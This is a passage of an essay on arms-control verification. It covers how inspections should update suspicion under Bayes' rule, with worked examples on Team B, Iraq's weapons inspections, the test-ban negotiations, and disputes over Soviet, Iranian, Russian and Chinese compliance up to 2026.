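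Kennedy seems to have kept looking for a way to reduce the number of Minuteman missiles. In early 1963 he asked his staff more than once for a history of the missile gap, and Naftali suspects that he wanted ammunition against the Minuteman budget. He got a memorandum of about 24 pages, but the force still grew to 1,000 missiles. The Joint Chiefs eventually exceeded their original goal through multiple warheads. The Air Force later fitted 550 of the missiles with three warheads each, for a total of more than 2,000.

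### The Soviet response

The Soviet Union did eventually build a large ICBM force. By 1963, according to an estimate published by the State Department, American analysts expected it to have 250 to 350 launchers by mid-1965. Kaplan thinks the American build-up may have spurred the Soviet one, though he concedes that others believe Moscow would have expanded its force anyway.

The timing supports part of each view. The Soviet Union began urgent work on its second generation of ICBMs in about 1958, before Kennedy took office, so his missile buildup cannot have started that program. Penkovsky warned in 1961 that the whole Soviet economy was working toward a large force. But American plans could have affected how large the Soviet force became. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* says that the estimates of the 1960s failed to recognize the sacrifices Soviet leaders would make to match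 or exceed American deployments. This suggests Soviet leaders were measuring themselves against the United States, although it does not prove that they would have stopped at fewer missiles if the Americans had.

Naftali argues that exposing the bluff had a more immediate effect. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, said in a speech that the United States was ahead. Khrushchev's security policy had depended on the Americans not finding this out. According to Soviet records, he told his colleagues that war was now possible. Naftali believes Khrushchev's attempts to frighten the United States by other means led to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. Naftali admits that nobody can know whether Khrushchev would have behaved differently if Kennedy had told him in private. Kennedy had a secret channel to Khrushchev at the time, but Naftali found no record of anyone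 in the administration suggesting he use it.

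## Why suspicion can survive inspections

Satellite pictures corrected the belief in a missile gap because American analysts knew how much ground the cameras had covered and what a launch site looked like from above. In other cases, inspectors have searched for weapons and found none, but a suspicious government has stayed almost as suspicious. That government may be reasoning badly, or it may have good reason to think the inspectors would have missed any weapons.

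### How much a clean report should reassure

Bayes' rule specifies how much new evidence should change a probability. To apply it, a government compares how likely the evidence would be if its suspicion were true with how likely it would be if the suspicion were false.

Suppose Aren's suspicion of Boria, q, is 30 percent, and inspectors look for nerve gas in Boria once a year. Each year, they have an 80 percent chance of flagging Boria if it is making gas (the detection rate, h) and a 10 percent chance of flagging it if it is not (the false-alarm rate, f). False alarms may occur because some pesticides leave similar traces.

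Now imagine 1,000 states just like Boria. Of the 300 that are making gas, the inspectors flag 240 and miss 60. Of the 700 honest ones, they flag 70 and clear 630. That makes 690 clean reports, of which 60 are wrong, so a clean report should lower Aren's suspicion to 60/690, or about 9 percent. An alarm should raise it to 240/310, or about 77 percent. In general, suspicion becomes:

- after a clean report: q(1 − h) / (q(1 − h) + (1 − q)(1 − f))
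- after an alarm: qh / (qh + (1 − q)f)

Each year's result is the starting point for the next, so a second clean year lowers Aren's suspicion to about 2 percent. But if Aren's ministers believe that the inspectors would find a hidden plant only one time in five, the same reports tell them much less:

| Aren's suspicion | If it believes h is 80 percent | If it believes h is 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
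| At the start | 30 percent | 30 percent |
| After one clean year | 8.7 percent | 27.6 percent |
| After two clean years | 2.1 percent | 25.3 percent |
| After an alarm in the first year | 77.4 percent | 46.2 percent |

Clean inspections reassure a government more slowly if it doubts that the inspectors would find cheating. Aren would rather cheat when its suspicion is above its trust threshold, which was 25 percent in the original example and 3.8 percent when complying alone would mean permanent defeat. If Aren trusts the inspectors, one clean year brings its suspicion below 25 percent, and two bring it below 3.8 percent. If it thinks they are poor, it needs three clean years to get below 25 percent and 21 to get below 3.8 percent.

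These figures are correct only if each year's inspection is an independent test. If the inspectors missed a plant because it lies under a mountain, they will probably miss it next year too, so a second clean report is little further evidence that Boria is complying. Aren may also be unsure how good the inspectors are. If it thinks h is equally likely to be 80 or 20 percent, three clean years lower its suspicion from 30 percent to 19, then 15, then 13. By then, Aren's remaining suspicion is almost entirely that Boria is cheating and hiding the gas well enough that inspectors will probably miss it.

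### When finding nothing looks like proof of hiding

If Aren thinks the inspectors are as likely to flag an honest state as a cheater, a clean report should not change its mind. It might even think a cheater would work harder to look innocent than an honest state would. If it puts h, the chance that inspectors flag a cheater, at 5 percent, below the 10 percent false-alarm rate, a clean report raises its suspicion slightly, from 30 to 31 percent.

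This view can be reasonable, but a government that holds it must also accept that an alarm should lower its suspicion. In this example, an alarm would lower Aren's suspicion to 18 percent. Aren's levels of suspicion after the two possible results, weighted by the probability of each result, must average to the 30 percent it started with. If Aren would become more suspicious whatever the inspectors reported, it should have been more suspicious before they went. No inspection could then count in Boria's favor, which would make the suspicion unfalsifiable.

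The outside reviewers of Team B, led by the historian Richard Pipes, came close to this kind of reasoning in 1976, when the director of the CIA asked them to reexamine the evidence on Soviet strategic forces. In their report, published in declassified form as the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), they acknowledge that the organizers deliberately chose people with a more somber view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies had. They also admit that they had at most 12 weeks and that the work suffered from haste.

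One paper in the Team B report deals with Soviet efforts to find American missile submarines, which were safe from attack only as long as they stayed hidden. The National Intelligence Estimates had said since 1971 that the Soviet Union could not detect these submarines in the open ocean on a large enough scale, and the 1975 estimate gave the effort little chance of success in the next ten years. Team B pointed to heavy Soviet spending on ways to detect submarines without using sound, including magnetic sensors, radar and lasers. It wrote that, given this spending, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand", and suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed one. No treaty banned such a system, but a government could reason about a treaty violation in the same way.

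Team B's argument is partly right, because failing to notice a system does make a hidden one more likely. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the research has failed, a 50 percent chance that it has produced a system Americans would notice, and a 10 percent chance that it has produced one they would not. If they notice no system, the second possibility drops out. The chance of a hidden system doubles to 20 percent, but the chance of failure also doubles, to 80 percent, so the overall chance that the research succeeded falls from 60 percent to 20. Team B drew attention to the hidden system and neglected the failure. An analyst could still reach Team B's conclusion by being almost certain from the start that so much spending must have produced a working system, but the conclusion would then depend mostly on that initial certainty and very little on the failure to notice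 a system.

Team B also had better arguments. By the estimates' own account, American knowledge of the Soviet research was poor, so a firm ten-year forecast of failure was hard to defend. Team B claimed only that the chance of Soviet success was not zero, and it asked for neutral scientists to review the evidence, much of which the Navy tightly controlled. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits the exercise with exposing the habit of assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. The Senate Intelligence Committee objected that the team represented only one segment of opinion.

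Team B also suggested that readers might wonder whether the forecast of failure reflected a wish to protect the American submarine missile program. A government that suspects its own analysts of having a motive to reassure can therefore dismiss their reassuring reports without thinking its rival is especially cunning.

### What the inspectors found in Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council forbade Iraq to have nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometers, and made relief from economic sanctions depend on cooperation with inspectors. The inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. A new commission, UNMOVIC, began inspections on November 27, 2002, under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. Blix (2003) told the council in his *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* that there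 had been no inspections for four years.

By the end of February 2003, Blix's teams had made more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites. According to a summary of their report by the New Zealand news site Scoop, they never gave notice, nearly always got in promptly, and saw no convincing evidence that the Iraqis knew they were coming. They found very little. ReliefWeb's *No illicit weapons found so far* describes a small number of empty chemical munitions, and the inspectors were also dealing with two types of missile that exceeded the permitted range by about 30 kilometers.

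Blix left open whether Iraq still had banned weapons. UN News' *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'* (2003) reported his view in January that Iraq was giving inspectors access but not resolving the questions about its old weapons. In February, according to the British Iraq Inquiry, he said that the weapons Iraq had not accounted for might not exist, but that Iraq had to provide evidence. On March 7 he told the council that the remaining work would take months. According to the United Nations, the inspections stopped eleven days later because the secretary-general had decided to withdraw UN staff. The American-led invasion followed.

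The postwar search in Iraq found no stockpiles. PBS reports that Charles Duelfer, who led the search in its later stages, concluded that Iraq had chosen not to keep militarily significant amounts of these weapons after 1991. He also said that Iraq's decision to let the inspectors back in was a key sign that it had no large stockpiles.

### Why Washington was not reassured

American officials had strong reasons to doubt an inspection in Iraq that found nothing. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programs stay civilian, monitored Iraqi reactors. Its inspectors did not know that Iraq was enriching uranium, or that a group at Tuwaitha, the nuclear center that housed the reactors, had been working on a bomb since 1987. The United States discovered the extent of the program only after the Gulf War. Mohamed ElBaradei, a later head of the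 agency, compared it to "a beat cop with a blindfold". *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study that draws on captured Iraqi records, cites two historians who think Iraq would probably have had nuclear weapons in the 1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait.

Then, in August 1995, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamil fled to Jordan. He revealed that Iraq had loaded biological agents into missile warheads and had rushed to try to build a nuclear weapon before the Gulf War. Iraq responded by leaving boxes of secret documents in a henhouse on Kamil's chicken farm and hinting that inspectors should look there. The CIA later judged that Iraq had genuinely been trying to come clean while saving face, but at the time the documents made it look expert at deception. Vice President Dick Cheney and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld both concluded that defectors reveal more than inspectors find, which amounts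 to a low estimate of h.

A government with this experience would also begin with more suspicion than Aren's 30 percent. If it starts at 90 percent and thinks inspectors would find violations 80 percent of the time, one clean round lowers its suspicion only to 67 percent, and it takes three to reach 9 percent. If it thinks they would find violations only 20 percent of the time, one clean round leaves its suspicion at 89 percent. Repeated rounds take time, and the inspectors of 2002 and 2003 had less than four months.

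But the IAEA's failure in the 1980s was a poor guide to what these inspectors could do. The agency had mostly visited facilities that Iraq had declared, whereas Blix's teams could arrive unannounced almost anywhere, so Washington should have raised its estimate of h. Meanwhile, American analysts had begun to treat evidence against their theory as evidence for it. When Iraq tried to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, most of the intelligence agencies thought they were for enriching uranium. Iraq said, correctly, that they were for artillery rockets, but these analysts took that for a cover story. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had cleaned up suspicious sites before inspectors arrived. Blix replied that the evidence could be interpreted differently. If officials accept Powell's argument without independent evidence of a cleanup, they will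 count an empty site against Iraq as much as one containing banned material.

Better inspections might not have prevented the war. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides scholars into those who think the Bush administration wanted mainly to remove the threat from Iraq's weapons and its supposed links to terrorists, and those who think it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. In April 2002, months before the inspectors returned, President George W. Bush said publicly that he had made up his mind that Saddam needed to go. If that decision was final, the charge about weapons was at most a supporting reason. Whatever role the analysts' mistakes played in the decision, they still show how inspectors' reports of no violations can fail to reduce suspicion.

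### Why Iraq did not clear itself

Iraq made the inspectors' work much harder by secretly destroying most of its undeclared weapons in 1991, along with many of the records that could have proved their destruction. Kamil, who was then running the weapons programs, had advised declaring only what the UN and the IAEA already knew. The leaders expected inspections and sanctions to end quickly, and feared that a full confession would give the United States a pretext to attack. When they later wanted to show that the weapons were gone, they no longer had much of the evidence.

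By the mid-1990s, Iraq's leaders also doubted that honesty would help. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said in 1997 that the United States disagreed with countries that wanted to lift sanctions if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. In 1998, shortly before he stopped cooperating, he assured them in private that Iraq had no hidden weapons, "not even one screw". *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) describes how sanctions stayed in place whether Iraq disclosed more or continued to deny. The problem was made worse by officials' fear that Saddam would punish them even for disclosures he had authorized.

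Another explanation is that Saddam wanted his enemies to think he might still be armed. In Duelfer's account, quoted by the British disarmament group the Acronym Institute, Saddam said he had deliberately left an ambiguous impression to deter Iran. According to RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, many senior Iraqi officers were themselves unsure until late 2002 whether the country had such weapons. *Sanctions with Inspectors* finds no new evidence of deliberate ambiguity in the Iraqi records and puts more weight on fear of punishment for past cheating. Fear of punishment fits the records better for the early 1990s, when Iraq was hiding its past from inspectors, not from Iran. But Saddam could have had both motives, and his statement is hard to check because he made it after his capture.

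Innocent states may also obstruct inspectors, to hide old crimes or bluff enemies, and this makes obstruction weaker evidence of guilt. Suppose a state thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival is cheating, and 90 percent of guilty states obstruct inspectors. If only 10 percent of innocent states do the same, obstruction by the rival should raise that estimate to 79 percent. If half of innocent states obstruct, it should raise the estimate only to 44 percent.

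### When openness can invite an attack

An unarmed state may have another reason to keep inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman worry that inspectors will learn how to attack a military base. Baliga and Sjöström describe a danger that exists even if inspectors learn only whether a country is armed.

In the simplest model, a large power must decide whether to attack a small one that may have acquired weapons of mass destruction. The large power can see how much the small one has invested in weapons, so it knows the probability that the small one is armed. Only the small power knows whether the program succeeded. It can prove the truth, because inspectors in the model never clear an armed country. But it doesn't know what the large power wants. A fearful power would like peace but attacks if the small country is too likely to be armed, because the weapons might reach terrorists. A greedy power wants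 the small country's resources and attacks if that country is too likely to be unarmed.

If the small power knew its rival was fearful, it would invite inspectors whenever it was unarmed, so the rival could take a refusal as an admission that it had weapons. If it knew its rival was greedy, it would display any weapons it had. Secrecy helps only when the small power is unsure of its rival's motives, or when it has several enemies with different motives, as Iraq arguably did with the United States and Iran.

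Suppose a greedy power will not attack a small country that has at least a 20 percent chance of being armed, and a fearful power will not attack if that chance is below 40 percent. The country can invest just enough to have a 20 percent chance of weapons and say nothing, and neither kind of power attacks. If a world government then forces the country to reveal whether it is armed, a fearful power attacks if it is, and a greedy one attacks if it is not. When the two motives are equally likely, this raises the chance of an attack from zero to 50 percent. If greed is more likely, the country also has reason to invest more, because it is then safer with weapons than without them.

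Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, analyze a fuller version in which the large power cannot see the small country's investment in weapons. The large power may be a dove that never wants to attack an unarmed country, a hawk that wants to attack even an armed one, or an opportunist that attacks only if it thinks the country is weak enough. There is also a small chance that the small country's leader is "crazy" and would share weapons with terrorists. This discourages even a normal leader from displaying weapons, because he might look crazy.

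In this version, inspectors cost little and never make mistakes. Under full disclosure, the small country always tries to arm unless weapons are too expensive, because the large power cannot commit to sparing it if it is unarmed. Under secrecy, the large power's doubt gives the small country some protection, so it may not try to build weapons. The result depends on what weapons cost. If they are expensive enough, the small country will not try to build them even when everyone can see that it is unarmed, and inspections are useful in the ordinary way. If they are cheap, it will very probably try in either case, and at least the opportunistic type of large power prefers to know whether it is armed. At intermediate costs, secrecy can leave even the large power better off, whatever its type.

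The model describes a weak country that a stronger one might invade. Two great powers that can deter each other by other means would risk much less by proving they lacked one banned weapon. The model also leaves out the possibility that inspectors could be fooled, which was Washington's main doubt about Iraq.

### How false alarms build up

Real inspectors make both kinds of mistake, and false alarms become more common as they check more sites. Suppose they check ten sites in Boria, and each innocent site has a 1 percent chance of setting off an alarm in a given year. An honest Boria then has about a 10 percent chance of at least one false alarm that year, the rate in Aren's original calculation. The chance rises to 63 percent at 100 sites and 97 percent at 350, roughly the number Blix's teams visited.

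When inspectors check 100 sites, an alarm at one of them is therefore weak evidence of cheating. Suppose that Boria, if it is cheating, has one secret plant among the 100, and that inspectors would catch it 80 percent of the time. News of at least one alarm should then raise Aren's suspicion from 30 percent to only about 38.5 percent. If Aren's cabinet reacted as if there were only ten sites, its suspicion would wrongly jump to nearly 80 percent. Anyone searching a country for hidden data centers would have the same difficulty.

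American intelligence analysts made a mistake of this sort before the Iraq war. They believed that a certain type of tanker truck in satellite pictures was a sign of chemical weapons. From the spring of 2002 they saw more of these trucks at Iraqi depots, and concluded that Iraq was moving chemical weapons and had started making them again. But in March 2002 the United States had greatly expanded its photography of suspect sites, including depots it had not regularly photographed before. Not all the analysts knew this. More pictures would have shown more trucks even if the Iraqis had changed nothing. After the war, analysts re-examined one of the most suspicious sites and concluded that the activity there had been ordinary maintenance and supply work.

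Inspectors can clear up many alarms by visiting the site, as the Soviet visitors did with the road salt at Fort Detrick. A clean record also limits how much suspicion an alarm creates. If Boria's first inspection produces an alarm, Aren's suspicion rises from 30 to 77 percent. If the alarm follows two clean years, suspicion reaches only about 14 percent, and after three clean years it reaches 3.6 percent, just below the stricter trust threshold.

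*Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* makes a related point about American officials who wanted verification to produce unambiguous evidence of Soviet violations. A reliable system gives an inspecting government more reason to trust an alarm, but also more reason to doubt that its rival would have dared to cheat. If inspections deter cheating so well that Aren's suspicion before an alarm is 5 percent instead of 30, an alarm raises it to only 30 percent. The better system can leave officials less certain what an alarm means while still preventing more violations and mistaken reactions.

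A good record does less to reduce suspicion if Boria could have changed its policy. The calculation assumes that Boria has either cheated all along or complied all along, so three clean years count fully as evidence about the fourth. If a new government has just taken power in Boria, those years are much weaker evidence of what its factories are making now.

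## Domestic opponents and the charge that the other side cheats

Before the Iraq war, American officials doubted the inspectors partly because earlier inspectors had missed so much. In most countries that consider an arms treaty, some officers, scientists and politicians would rather have the weapons. Evidence that the rival cheats helps their case, so they have a reason to encourage such doubts whatever inspectors find. Their accusations have more often led governments to reject or leave agreements openly than to break them in secret, though an open exit can cause much the same fear on the other side.

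### Why the charge is useful

An accusation of cheating is hard to disprove. If a minister in Aren says that Boria is hiding nerve gas, Boria can open the building he names, but not every building in the country. The minister can also say that his evidence is secret, which may be true but prevents critics from checking it.

The charge also shifts the blame. Suppose a general in Aren wants nerve gas for a war with a third country. If he says so, he has to persuade the cabinet that the gas is worth losing a popular treaty. If he says instead that Boria already has gas, he is asking only for equality, and Boria gets the blame for ending the treaty.

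The charge of cheating can also turn a dispute about goals into one about monitoring. The political scientist Nancy Gallagher describes this in *The Politics of Verification* (1999), a history of attempts to verify nuclear agreements. In Daley's summary of her argument, technical evidence limits the range of sensible opinions, because instruments have known detection limits and false-alarm rates. But politicians decide how much of the remaining risk is tolerable, and some use real uncertainty strategically. A senator who wants nuclear testing to continue can avoid defending the tests by saying he would vote for a ban if it were verifiable. Supporters of the ban then propose better instruments, and the two sides argue about seismology even though they would still disagree about testing if every seismometer were perfect.

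Supporters have their own reasons to distort the evidence, since they could lose the treaty if a violation were proven. Opponents may sincerely believe what they say, but they often claim only that the rival could cheat without being caught, not that it is cheating. A cabinet that misremembers this as a claim of actual cheating will become more suspicious without any new evidence.

### The test-ban dispute, 1958–1963

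In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could monitor a ban on nuclear tests. They concluded that about 180 monitoring posts could detect and identify explosions down to about five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating that October and soon stopped testing.

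Within months, American officials were saying that the Geneva conclusion had been too optimistic. New data from underground tests in Nevada suggested that many more earthquakes would be hard to tell from explosions. Then physicists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, calculated that a state could muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Edward Teller, who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory and was the best-known opponent of a ban, argued that Moscow could therefore go on testing in secret. He also thought the United States needed tests to develop new weapons, so he would probably have opposed a ban even if seismometers could detect every violation.

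Teller was right that muffling works, regardless of his motive, and an American experiment confirmed it in 1966. Its usefulness to a cheater was much less certain. According to Daley, it depended on assumptions about geology, construction, containment and the other traces such a test would leave. Opponents chose the assumptions most favorable to the cheater and treated any remaining chance of cheating as disqualifying. Supporters stressed how difficult the deception would be and how much a state would lose if caught.

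Soviet negotiators suspected that the Americans were using the new data to back out, and they regarded inspectors as spies. The two sides still came close to a partial agreement in early 1960, before the loss of the U-2 that May wrecked a summit in Paris. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing in the atmosphere after months of secret preparation. The moratorium was voluntary, so this was not cheating, but it gave the ban's opponents a good argument because Soviet diplomats had been discussing a permanent ban in Geneva during the preparations.

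The United States at first asked for 20 on-site inspections a year and gradually came down to seven. The Soviet Union had withdrawn an earlier offer to allow inspections, but Khrushchev renewed it in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, with a maximum of three. He apparently believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had hinted that so few would be enough, which Dean denied. The following spring Khrushchev told Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, that he had talked his ministers into accepting three inspections and that the Americans had made him look foolish by demanding more. President Kennedy also had to win support at home, because a treaty needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

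A simple calculation shows what the difference between three and seven was worth. Suppose that seismometers record 50 unexplained tremors in the Soviet Union in a year, that some of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose at random which to visit:

| Secret tests among the 50 tremors | Chance that three inspections reach at least one | Chance that seven inspections reach at least one |
|---|---|---|
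| 1 | 6 percent | 14 percent |
| 5 | 28 percent | 55 percent |

Real inspectors would go to the most suspicious tremors, so their chances would be better. Seven inspections are clearly worth more than three, but the table doesn't show whether 55 percent is enough or 28 percent is too little. That depends on how much the United States would lose from five secret tests and how much the Soviet Union would fear exposure. Many American opponents of a ban considered even seven inspections too few.

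The three governments gave up on a complete ban. The treaty they signed in August 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect without sending inspectors. Underground tests remained legal. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had made a vigorous underground testing program a condition of their support, and the United States conducted more tests after the treaty than before it.

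The people who warned of secret Soviet tests therefore kept most of the American testing they wanted. Testing continued partly because of their warnings, but also because the Soviet military wanted to test and Khrushchev refused the inspections that might have won over some senators.

### Charges against Moscow in the 1980s

Later disputes can be compared by asking who made the charge, whether it was true and what followed.

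| Dispute | Who made the charge | Was it true? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet violations, from 1984 | Reagan administration | Some charges were, others probably not | The United States exceeded the SALT II limits in 1986 |
| Test-ban treaty, 1999 | Republican senators | A prediction about future cheating | The Senate rejected the treaty, but American testing did not resume |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2018 | Trump administration and Israel | Iran had lied about its past, but it was keeping the deal's limits | The United States withdrew, and Iran openly exceeded the limits from 2019 |
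| INF treaty, 2019 | Obama and Trump administrations, then NATO | Yes, on the available evidence | The United States withdrew, and the treaty ended |
| Secret nuclear tests, 2025–26 | Trump administration | Not established publicly | No known American nuclear explosion by early December 2026 |

In January 1984 President Ronald Reagan sent Congress the first of a series of reports accusing the Soviet Union of breaking arms agreements. Reagan had campaigned against one of these agreements, SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev had signed in 1979 to limit long-range missiles and bombers. The Senate never approved it, but both governments said they would respect its limits as long as the other did.

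Some of the charges in the reports were better founded than others. The reports correctly said that the Soviet Union had an illegal biological weapons program. They also said that it had supplied toxins for attacks in Laos and Cambodia, but scientists who examined samples of this "yellow rain" found that much of it was bee droppings. A third charge was that Soviet underground tests had probably exceeded 150 kilotons, the limit set by the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes how arguments over Soviet cheating held up that treaty in the Senate during the Reagan administration. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites. The two governments then agreed on new verification rules, and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously in 1990. By then, most seismologists had concluded that American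 analysts had been overestimating the size of Soviet tests.

The most important charge concerned a huge radar that American satellites photographed in 1983, while it was under construction near Krasnoyarsk in central Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars for missile attacks only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because a radar deep inside the country could help to guide a nationwide missile defense. The Krasnoyarsk radar was hundreds of kilometers from the nearest border and faced across Siberia. The Soviet government insisted that it was for tracking satellites. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to parliament that the radar violated the treaty, and the government agreed to tear it down.

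The accusers were right that the Krasnoyarsk radar violated the treaty, but probably wrong that it was meant to guide interceptors. Soviet planners seem to have wanted to close a gap in their early-warning coverage, and to have chosen Krasnoyarsk because building in the far north would have cost much more. American congressmen who visited in 1987 found that the radar was years from completion and did not look well suited to guiding interceptors.

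In November 1985, just before Reagan's first summit with Mikhail Gorbachev, newspapers published a letter in which Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the president not to promise to keep observing SALT II. The following May, Reagan cited Soviet violations and announced that the SALT II limits would no longer govern American forces. In November 1986 the United States exceeded one of the limits by equipping another bomber with cruise missiles. Some of the violations Reagan cited concerned SALT II, including a missile that American officials considered a forbidden new type. But the radar violated a different treaty, and adding a bomber did not correct that violation.

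In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's missile bases, so Reagan was not simply looking for a way out of arms control. Moscow had said it would keep to the SALT II limits for the time being, so the American decision did not set off the reaction that theories of spiraling fear might predict.

### A rejected treaty and two withdrawals

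The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans the underground tests that the 1963 treaty allowed. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Republican senators argued that it would hamper the modernization of American nuclear weapons and that rivals would find ways to cheat undetected. A senator who cared little about new warheads could still worry about cheating. In October 1999 the treaty received 48 Senate votes, short of the 67 it needed.

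The United States continued its own moratorium, so the fear of cheating did not lead it to test. But the Senate's vote helped to keep the treaty from taking effect, because 44 named states must ratify it first. Nine of those ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty allows inspectors to visit the site of a suspicious event at short notice, but only once it is in force. Senators who rejected the treaty because they doubted that cheating could be detected therefore helped to block these inspections, which are one of the best ways to detect it. Other states could still have blocked the treaty if the Senate had approved it.

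The 2015 Iran deal limited Iran's uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. In April 2018 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented documents that Israeli agents had taken from a warehouse in Tehran and said they proved that Iran had lied about its nuclear program. President Donald Trump cited them eight days later when he announced that the United States was leaving the deal. The documents mostly described work on a bomb before 2004, and the IAEA had already concluded in 2015 that Iran had done such work. The IAEA had also repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the deal's limits, with small exceptions over heavy water.

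Trump objected mainly to the deal's terms. Some of the limits would expire, and the deal did not cover missiles or Iran's support for armed groups in the region. He feared what Iran could do lawfully or would do later, so the inspectors' favorable reports could not resolve his complaints. The charge of lying supported a decision that had other causes. Iran kept to the limits for about a year after the American withdrawal, then openly exceeded them one after another. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to the level used in weapons. Critics of the deal could say this proved them right about Iran, and its defenders could blame the withdrawal.

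The charge that ended the INF treaty had much better support. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. In 2014 the Obama administration, which wanted to preserve the treaty, accused Russia of testing one. Russia at first denied that any such missile existed, then acknowledged it but said its range was just under 500 kilometers. In December 2018 all NATO governments endorsed the American finding, although Washington had published little of the evidence. In 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia was firing the missile at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometers.

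Trump withdrew from the INF Treaty in August 2019, and the American military tested a missile of the formerly banned type within three weeks. Besides Russia's violations, he and his advisers were concerned that China, which had never joined the treaty, had built many such missiles. In a speech to the Conference on Disarmament on February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, gave only the Russian violations as a reason for leaving. He said they had put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage" and added that American missiles in the once-forbidden range were nearly ready for deployment (Conference on Disarmament, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, 2026). The charge against Russia was true, but it was probably only part of the reason the United States left.

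### The allegations of secret nuclear tests

On October 30, 2025, Trump wrote that he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programs. His meaning was unclear. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein 2025) points out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that some people thought the order concerned missiles. According to Newsday, Energy Secretary Chris Wright later said the tests would not include nuclear explosions.

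DiNanno said in the same Geneva speech that Trump had been referring to secret Russian and Chinese tests. The United States had already accused Russia in its compliance reports of very small tests that produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. The charge against China was new. DiNanno said that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on June 22, 2020, and had muffled them to escape detection. He also said that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, but he did not give the yield of the 2020 explosion.

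Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the test ban. In 2019 the State Department had expressed only "concerns". A secret test would break China's promises as a signatory and its voluntary moratorium, but it would not be cheating in the strict sense because the treaty is not in force. A Chinese spokesman called the charge groundless and said Washington was inventing a pretext for its own tests. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reports that Russia also denies testing.

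The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of stations that detect nuclear explosions. In *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, issued on the day of DiNanno's speech, Floyd (2026) said that the network had not detected anything consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged test, and that it could detect explosions of about 500 tons or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb. In an interview published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), an ambassador cited the first part of this statement to dispute the American charge. But the network would probably have missed a very small explosion, so the lack of a detection is only weak evidence that China did not test.

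Eleven days later, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw gave more details, including a time and a seismic magnitude of 2.75. The CTBTO (2026) then said its stations had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart at about that time. Both events were far below the 500-ton level, and the organization could not confidently determine their cause from these data alone.

Other specialists were no more certain. Liang reports that NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, found a signal whose shape could fit either an explosion or an earthquake, especially since only one good station recorded it, and could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. According to IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reached much the same conclusion from satellite pictures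 of the Chinese test site. In February, PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) noted that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the charge, although it fitted earlier speculation by independent experts. American agencies may have better evidence that they have not released.

Yeaw said that "equal basis" meant a response to what Russia and China had done, not huge explosions in the atmosphere. Such a response could include very small underground tests. By late September 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, the United States had not resumed nuclear testing and Trump had not repeated his statement that it would. On September 30 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American warheads, set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada. The agency said the experiment was meant to improve detection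 of muffled nuclear tests, of the kind it said China had conducted (NNSA 2026). The treaty would have allowed the explosion because it was not nuclear.

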